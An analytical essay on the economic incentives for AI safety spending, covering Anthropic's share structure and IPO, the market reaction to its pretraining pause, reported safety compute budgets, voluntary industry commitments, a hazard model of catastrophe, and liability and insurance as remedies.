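Most of Anthropic's owners have almost no say in how careful the company is. It has five classes of stock, of which the public could buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table covers the four classes most relevant here.

| Who holds it | Class | Claim on profits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
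| The seven co-founders, jointly | F (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| The public, and the founders' own ordinary shares | A | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | N | Yes | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The general vote elects the other three directors. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they choose all three if most of them agree. If they can't agree, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

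The trustees choose their own successors. The current four come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and found that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, published a few weeks earlier, loops (2026) found no provision in the pre-listing charter for overriding the trust, but presumed that the trust's unpublished agreement contained one.

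A Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter examines companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. There have been only three such companies, according to Fortune (2026), and two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, have had serious breakdowns.

Anthropic's structure lets it do expensive safety work without the approval of impatient shareholders, but it also leaves shareholders who worry about safety unable to insist on more of that work. The founders have less money at stake than their votes suggest. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A decision that cost shareholders $10 billion would cost Amodei about $200 million on paper, or $40 million after the pledge. The founders may therefore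 be more willing than most executives to give up profit, but then safety depends on their values and has little to do with investors' good opinion.

Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a low share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and makes its shares less attractive as pay for researchers. Any preference for safety among investors would therefore have to show up in the share price.

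### Protests and the share price

Anthropic's reputation among safety researchers was getting worse in the month of the listing. A few days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to the crowd. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to create a race to the top.

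The shares rose by as much as 39% that day and closed 17% above the offer price. On the second day they fell 8.5%, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, while the chip maker Nvidia lost 14%. They dropped into the $70s the following week, then recovered, and closed at $106.45 on November 30. At that price the company was worth $1.42 trillion. (The $1.5 trillion at the listing was higher, despite the lower share price, because it counted shares that staff and others may receive later.)

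None of these swings seems to have much to do with the protesters. Investors were worried about the cost of the AI boom and about turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had been forced out and then returned. The coalition published its statement before trading began, so the offer price might already have reflected it. But that price was above the expected range, which doesn't suggest that the statement put many buyers off.

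The researchers' criticism could still make it harder for Anthropic to hire. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and a company that needs to recruit such people risks more by losing their respect than by losing a fund manager's. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff and depends on that community less than it once did.

### The rise on November 30

On Monday, November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86% (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, in Korean). The day's gain added about $190 billion to the company's value.

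An event study would first subtract the movement expected from the market. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, 2.9 percentage points of the rise would be due to the market, leaving an abnormal return of about 13%, or $160 billion. Deciding what caused that return is difficult.

Investors may have been rewarding safety. 정 reported the view that the stricter measures had raised confidence in the company, and the timing of the gain fits that view. The size of the gain is harder to explain by safety. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is a little under $8 billion per six weeks, and the abnormal gain was about 20 times that six-week figure. For safety to account for all of the gain, investors would have had to learn something important about how Anthropic would behave for years to come, but they already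 knew that it talked about safety more than its rivals.

Investors may instead have thought the delay harmless and bought the shares for other reasons. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and even if the delay eventually cost it six full weeks of revenue, the loss would be about 0.6% of the company's value on the Friday before. A fall of that size would be too small to notice in a share price that often moved by 8% or more in a day. The shares could therefore have risen even if investors mildly disliked the delay.

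Reuters reported on the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and rumors of a breakthrough had circulated all weekend. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considered this the most important of several causes of the stock's rise. Shares in cybersecurity companies also jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%, which a delay in training one model would hardly explain.

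Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 7.4%. Its large stake in Anthropic gained only about $25 billion, far too little to account for that rise in a company worth trillions, so something was also raising the value of other AI companies.

The rally had also started before the announcement. Anthropic's shares had been trading below the offer price, and they gained 10.98% on the previous trading day as bargain hunters bought them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). More than half of Monday's rise came after the market opened, although investors already knew about the delay by then. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, also cited favorable analysts and the planned launch of futures on the shares as support for the price.

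A delay can also be good news about a company's technology. Investors may have reasoned that only a developer with a comfortable lead would stop to improve its security, or that a model needing so much protection must be very powerful. If so, they were rewarding capability, and a developer that was behind could not expect the same response.

One event isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the measurement is weak. Economists normally use months of prices to estimate how much a share moves with the market, but Anthropic had traded on only six days before the announcement. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, reported that on one of those days, November 23, the shares fell while the Nasdaq 100 was up by more than 5%. The assumption that Anthropic's shares move twice as much as the market is therefore little more than a guess.

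Suppose the shares typically move by about 8 percentage points a day for reasons unrelated to the market, which is plausible for their first two weeks. A 13% jump is then about 1.6 times the usual movement, and researchers generally require about twice the usual movement for statistical significance. If the true effect of a safety delay were 1%, detecting it would take about 250 announcements like this one. Calmer trading would greatly reduce that number, and OpenAI may list in 2027, which would provide a second company to study. For now, the safest conclusion is that a short delay did not make the share price collapse. This matters because critics of a slowdown often assume that investors would never tolerate one.

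### The pressure to keep growing

Anthropic's investors had paid a price that assumed many years of fast growth. On its second day of trading, the company was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). An analyst at the research firm PitchBook said that the growth plan was already "largely priced in". Shareholders who buy at such a price lose money if growth is good but slower than the price assumes. Mills reported that developers preparing to list faced pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

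By the time of its listing, Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The cash from the listing easily covers that first year, so Anthropic can afford a pause of six weeks or even several months. It could not pause for years without breaking contracts or finding new investors, who would want to know when growth would resume.

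Some shareholders profit directly from Anthropic's spending. The seven buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in stages, as Anthropic received and installed its chips, so slower expansion would have meant slower funding. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares don't, but that there is no sign they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. They may not need to, since the contracts already assume rapid growth.

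### What large investors do elsewhere

Pension funds, insurers and fund managers own most of the shares in large companies, and they might be more patient than people who buy shares in a popular new listing. *Institutional Ownership and Corporate Sustainability Performance* (Scherer, Hahn and Endrikat, 2025) pooled 116 studies of the link between such institutions and companies' social and environmental records. It found that companies with more institutional owners later had better records, and that companies with better records later attracted more institutional owners.

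The first finding is encouraging because it suggests that large investors do more than pick companies that are already responsible. But the studies show which events tend to follow others, not necessarily which cause them. They also rely on broad sustainability scores, which, like the responsibility ratings in studies of profit, reveal little about conduct as costly as holding back a model.

Scherer and colleagues distinguish investors who care about sustainability because they expect it to be profitable from those who care for ethical reasons. The first group will support safety work only while it is profitable, so they add little to what a profit-seeking developer would do anyway. Ethical investors could push further, but only if they have power. Scherer and colleagues found that the link between investors and sustainability varies with the strength of shareholders' legal rights, the burden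 of regulation and how long investors hold their shares. In theory, strong voting rights let investors hold managers to their promises, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have very weak voting rights.

Shareholders in older technology companies can at least put resolutions to a vote. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a request for a report on its use of AI. That is a high share for a proposal that management opposed, and it shows that concern about AI extends beyond a few activists. However, such resolutions are normally advisory, and producing a report takes a company little effort. Investors would probably be much less willing to vote for delaying a product.

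The figures also mean different things at different companies. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold shares with extra votes that give them a majority. If founders with 60% of the votes oppose a resolution and it gets 20%, it fails by a wide margin even though half of all the other votes supported it. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, so a resolution could pass there if the biggest fund managers backed it.

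### Investors who own a bit of everything

A better argument for relying on large investors is that they already bear much of the harm that a developer does to others. An index fund holds shares in thousands of companies. If criminals use an AI model to shut down banks, hospitals and shops, the developer may lose nothing, but the fund loses money on every listed company the criminals attack. Scherer and colleagues mention climate change as a risk that such "universal owners" can't escape by selling one company and buying another.

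The earlier formula for safety spending shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fund owns the same fraction *f* of every listed company, and a share *q* of the harm from an AI disaster falls on those companies. The fund pays *f* of the developer's safety spending *s* and bears *f·q* of the harm, so its total cost is

f·(s + q·L·p₀·e^(−ks))

The fund would want the developer to spend as if the developer bore a share *q* of the harm, regardless of the size of the fund's holdings. In the earlier example, the developer bore a thousandth of the harm and spent about $10 billion too little. If *q* is 30%, the shortfall is $1.7 billion.

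A fund that owns every competitor also has little stake in which one wins. When a developer rushes out a model to take customers from a rival, it moves money from one of the fund's holdings to another, and the fund gains nothing in return for the extra risk. So in principle the fund should want all the developers to slow down.

In practice, *q* is very low for some of the worst harms, and the people with the most to lose from them often own no shares. Listed companies lose almost nothing when a stranger turns a woman's photograph into a fake nude. A pandemic would lower share prices, but those prices would reflect the deaths only as lost workers and customers.

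The same funds are also heavily invested in the AI boom. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 11.6% while Nvidia fell 47.5%, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Not all of that decline was due to AI, but anyone who owned the whole market had good reason to fear a sudden loss of confidence in AI. A long slowdown in AI would reduce sales of chips, power equipment and data centers, and investors would notice those losses long before any disaster it prevented would have happened.

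Fund managers, who cast the votes, also keep very little of what they save their clients. Suppose a manager owns 5% of every listed company on behalf of its clients and charges them 0.05% a year. If the manager persuades a developer to take a precaution that saves those companies $100 billion, its clients are $5 billion better off, but its own fees rise by only $2.5 million a year. That would pay for a few analysts to study AI safety, but hardly for a long dispute with a developer's management.

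Finally, these investors have little control over the AI developers that matter most. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders include Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%. Both are technology companies with their own AI businesses, and neither can vote its shares on general matters. OpenAI is not yet listed. The argument works best for a company like Microsoft, where index funds can vote their shares, and for a harm like a wave of cyberattacks, which would cause measurable losses for shareholders in other listed companies.

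## What AI developers have promised and spent on safety

Customers and investors seem to reward safety work mainly when it protects them. Developers also do other safety work, but they publish so little about their budgets that outsiders can barely estimate how much of it they do. Their public promises are somewhat easier to check.

### What developers spend

The most useful figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went into its AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic made the measurement itself, using labels that Gan describes as best-effort in *Safety Research and the Allocation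 of Frontier Compute* (2026).

Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers, so safety's share of the total is smaller. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. If research took the other 73%, safety research would have used about 4.4% of the total. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, so its safety research would have cost about $240 million, or roughly $1 billion a year. That is about 1.5% of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

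This is only a rough guide because it applies one week's percentage to three months of spending, and some of the 73% went to free users and internal tools. It also leaves out salaries, security and the cost of delays. Anthropic pointed out that safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the percentage doesn't measure its total safety effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026, in Chinese).

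Staff numbers would help show how much developers spend on safety, but the few available mostly describe changes. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the company's staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate is two years old and came from a critic of the company.

Estimates of OpenAI's computing costs don't separate safety from other research. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of those costs in 2024 and about half in 2025. Developers' own descriptions can be just as vague. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, which could mean 6% or 30%.

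*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would need better records than Anthropic keeps now, since it assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its prospectus. They would also have to decide how to count work that makes a model both safer and more useful.

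### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. The report relied on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, and OpenAI did not publish figures that could have confirmed or refuted this.

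OpenAI did not publicly explain the reported shortfall, but it later described the promise more broadly. That August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety across the entire company. This could include tests and filters that OpenAI needed anyway to sell its products.

Even OpenAI's original promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If a developer's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its starting amount is less than 1% of its total three years later.

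The reports did OpenAI no visible harm with investors, who valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, up from about $86 billion early that year. OpenAI's researchers reacted more strongly. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI founder, and Sutskever started a rival company. They may have had several reasons to leave, but researchers, unlike customers, could see how much computing power the team was getting.

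### The White House and Seoul commitments

Also in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested for dangerous abilities before release and to protect them from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. The first seven averaged 69%, ranging from 50% to 83%, according to the online reference work *Lab Behavior & Industry*. OpenAI scored highest. The average for all 16 was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, for which 11 scored zero.

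Companies have good reasons to keep some precautions secret, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company had weak security. But a company can't earn a reputation for keeping a promise if nobody can tell whether it did. The commitments had no penalties and did not require companies to explain any failure to meet them. The scores appeared two years after the first promises and had no visible effect on customers or investors.

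Companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each was supposed to say at what level it would consider a risk intolerable, and to promise not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, some after the deadline. The nonprofit SaferAI scored them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI judged the quality of the documents by a demanding standard that the companies had never promised to meet, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke a promise.

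Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. It gave no detailed public explanation for the delay. In the meantime, it raised $10 billion from lenders and investors.

Newer promises are still vague about resources. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, with checks by independent auditors and a board committee. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

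### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made a potentially much more expensive promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set stricter safety standards for more capable models. If Anthropic could not meet the standard for a more capable model, it would stop training such models until it could.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped this promise in its original form. A delay remained possible but would now depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But this problem was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is valuable only if the company keeps it when rivals don't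 stop.

The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic lists in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal from February was to build an automated system for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is evidence that Anthropic kept a promise about a danger to third parties, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent. However, Anthropic did not have to give up a model or a market to meet the goal.

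Anthropic may also change its goals, as long as it keeps a public record of the old ones. In Klein and Leffler's theory, reputation protects customers because a firm that promises good quality and sells poor quality loses its good name. Anthropic's freedom to change its goals weakens this protection, because a developer that openly rewrites a promise before breaking it has not deceived anyone. Customers who wanted the original promise can object, but few of them read safety policies.

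Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the change. Its dispute with the Pentagon peaked within days, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app store. That surge would have hidden any customers who left over the new policy. Most of the public probably heard only about the promise Anthropic was keeping, its refusal to allow certain military uses.

Even a promise that survives may depend on the developer's own judgment. The July 2026 version of the policy defines a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic reaches when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a METR report that Anthropic had probably already met it. Cotra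 works at METR but did not work on the report. If meeting a threshold triggers expensive precautions, the developer has a reason to wait for better evidence before concluding that it has met it.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Nine months after weakening its promise to stop, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of a model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

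Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks because it had decided that its next models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted the time mainly to make its models harder to steal and more likely to behave as intended. Amodei said that no accident or security breach had prompted the pause.

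In the months before the announcement, Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models. Nolan reports that they will stay there indefinitely and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following them. One hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's staff of just over 5,000, but they probably account for a larger share of staff costs because experienced people who can build frontier models are scarce.

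Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This pause could be the most expensive step, because Anthropic earns nothing from a model it can't sell, but the company gave no estimate of the cost.

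Anthropic can reverse all of these actions. Amodei described them as "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and wrote that it was adopting the 14-day wait "as an experiment". Investors did not punish Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares rose that day, though probably for other reasons as well.

### How much time the delay bought

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

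Both could be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic may start selling a new model six weeks later than planned, which matters a lot in a close race. But its researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so they may have better ones when training starts. In the forecast, the delay therefore sets Anthropic back commercially by much more time than it gives the world to prepare.

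The same model suggests that the 14-day wait would cause longer delays if Anthropic kept it up throughout the *takeoff*, the period of fast progress in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

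These estimates are uncertain, and the AI Futures Project favors a much longer slowdown. The estimates also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security gap, it could reduce the risk considerably even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considers the steps hopelessly small, like slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

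OpenAI has also slowed down for short periods. It paused training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such temporary changes a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support international tools for slowing all developers.

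### How much would be adequate

Nobody can calculate how much safety investment would be adequate for AI, because that depends on how likely a disaster is and how much each dollar reduces the risk. Experts have instead proposed rules of thumb and worked through scenarios.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devotes to safety is less than a fifth of that share. The comparison isn't exact, since budgets also include salaries, and safety research may need more people and fewer chips than other research. But for safety to reach a third of the whole budget, it would have to make up an unusually large share of Anthropic's other research spending.

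Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think the amount of research on making models more capable matters more. In their hypothetical example, a developer cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19%. The shares for other research, including safety, and for filters that check customers' requests each rise from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%.

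Slowing down in this way could bring in more revenue at first, because Anthropic's customers want more computing power than it can supply. But rivals could keep improving their models and later take those customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, by about a year. They think even that would probably not be enough, and would use the year to set up stronger rules.

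### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan's model compares taking more computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. One developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At this "full speed", the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

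The chance of catastrophe in any month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much the developer has learned about safety:

monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here *h* is the hazard from having a model of a given ability in existence for a month, and *k* is the hazard from each further step in ability. Both can change as the AI improves. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, and raising it by about 0.69 halves the hazard. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

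Safety knowledge grows faster when the developer spends more computing power on it, but with diminishing returns. If *s* is the share that goes to safety, the speed of learning relative to full speed is

½ + ½ × √(s/5%)

Half of the learning would therefore happen without any dedicated computing power, for example from watching models in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

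Gan then imagines a regulator that wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The value of those services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so each further cut in computing power hurts customers more than the last. The table gives the results when the cuts fall entirely on customers and capability research continues at full speed.

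| Policy | Safety share | Customer share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Same extra safety share throughout | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Extra safety early, in two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Extra safety early, in twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | The remainder | 51.0% |

Early safety work does more good because the knowledge it produces reduces the hazard in every later month. The services customers give up for it are also worth less early on, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. The best policy in the table cuts the total hazard roughly in half, from 1.39 to 0.71.

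These numbers come from a *calibration*, in which an economist chooses values for a model instead of measuring them. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also based the effectiveness of safety research on that scenario, on the assumption that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%. If the starting risk were 25%, the best policy would cut it to about 14%. The model normally assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. In one version where it continues, a policy with constant shares leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

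Even on Gan's main assumptions, 51% is far from safe. If the regulator let customers lose 69% of their services, the chance of catastrophe would still be 30%, with customers bearing the whole loss. Slowing capability research as well would lower it to 21%, assuming customers could use all the computing power that research no longer needed at the end.

Whether a developer should take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research depends on how much research already uses. In the main calibration, research becomes the cheaper source once it uses more than 64% of computing power. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should probably find more computing power for safety by slowing its capability research. That conclusion is uncertain because the 73% includes free users and internal tools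 as well as research.

In Gan's model, a regulator makes the choice and the developer obeys. The model has no prices, and it represents competition only through a rule that no stage of progress may fall more than 12 months behind schedule. "Customer-funded" means that customers receive less service, not that they agree to pay for safety. In a real market, many of them would move to a developer that had not cut its service, so one company would struggle to adopt the policy alone.

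A developer that believed the 75% figure would nevertheless have a strong selfish reason to do more. Raising its chance of survival from 25% to 49% would almost double its expected value, at a cost of about two months' services. It might still refuse if it thought a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, but a rule binding every developer would remove that objection. A developer that thought the risk was closer to 1% would have much less to gain and would probably resist the rule.

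## What liability, insurance and regulation add

Gan's hypothetical regulator can make every developer do more safety work than its customers would pay for. Real governments can let victims sue, require developers to carry insurance, or regulate them directly. Each addresses a different problem that reputation leaves unsolved.

### Letting victims sue

A stranger harmed by an AI model has no subscription to cancel, but may be able to sue the developer for compensation. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes the two basic rules. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable.

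In theory, strict liability and negligence both lead to adequate care. A company facing strict liability treats all of the harm it causes as its own cost, and a company facing negligence claims takes reasonable care to avoid having to pay. But under negligence, the company can ignore the risk that remains after it has taken reasonable care. Suppose a careful developer still has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, an expected cost of $50 million a year. The developer would consider that cost when deciding whether to release the model at all under strict liability, but not under negligence.

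Liability for negligence has a serious weakness for AI, where the most expensive safety measures are delays and decisions not to sell. A court can check whether a developer ran the usual tests, but it would struggle to say whether the developer should have waited another two months. Courts also tend to judge care by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, so a precaution that every developer skips may not count as negligence.

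Liability adds little where reputation already works. As Shavell explains, customers who understand a product's dangers pay less for it, which gives the company a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. People who don't buy the product have no such influence, so liability can do much more to protect them. In the earlier example, a developer that bore a thousandth of the harm from a disaster spent about $10 billion too little on safety. If courts could make it pay for half of the harm, the shortfall would be $1 billion.

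### Which harms courts can handle

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. The table applies these points to an everyday harm and a catastrophe.

| Question | A coding agent deletes a customer's records | A model helps someone start a pandemic |
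|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | The developer and the customer | Developers know their models and governments know more about pathogens, but nobody knows the risk well |
| Could the developer pay? | Usually | No |
| Would it face a lawsuit? | Probably, since the customer knows whose agent it was | Perhaps not, since nobody may be able to prove that the model helped |
| Which system costs less to run? | Liability, which costs money only after an accident | Unclear, since regulators must test many harmless models, but one prevented pandemic would repay the cost |

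Liability suits harms like the deleted records, while regulation is much better suited to harms like the pandemic. Many AI harms fall in between. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a large developer could afford the damages, but the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used. Shavell shows that courts can in principle compensate for missed cases by raising damages in the others. If victims trace only one attack in ten to the developer, damages should be ten times the harm, so a $500 million attack would cost the developer $5 billion, which Anthropic could pay but many smaller developers could not.

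Small harms also stay out of court because suing can cost more than any likely award, as it may for someone whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude. If few victims sue, the developer has little reason to take even a cheap precaution.

Liability also can't make a company lose more than it has, a limit that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes. If the loss of customers after a disaster would be enough to ruin a developer, the threat of lawsuits adds no further deterrent.

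Regulators can avoid this limit by requiring precautions or taxing the risk before the harm happens. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Anthropic could pay a tax of that size, which is about 15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, but it could never pay the $10 trillion. However, someone would have to estimate the chance of harm to set the tax, which is difficult.

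In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that can't tell which companies are most dangerous has to set one minimum standard for all of them. Companies that couldn't pay damages have to meet that standard even though the threat of lawsuits doesn't deter them. Liability then gives companies that could pay, and that know their products are unusually risky, a reason to exceed it.

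### When insurers make companies more careful

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because an insured company has less reason to prevent losses. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Whether it happens depends on how well the insurer can verify the company's safety work. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $1 billion claim, so that a fair premium is $20 million. If $4 million of testing would halve the risk, and the insurer can verify the testing, the premium falls to $10 million and the developer gains $6 million by testing. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays at $20 million and the developer saves $4 million by not testing.

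Some insurers do more than adjust prices. American car insurers paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and charges each plant according to what they find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, uses such cases to explain when insurers reduce harm.

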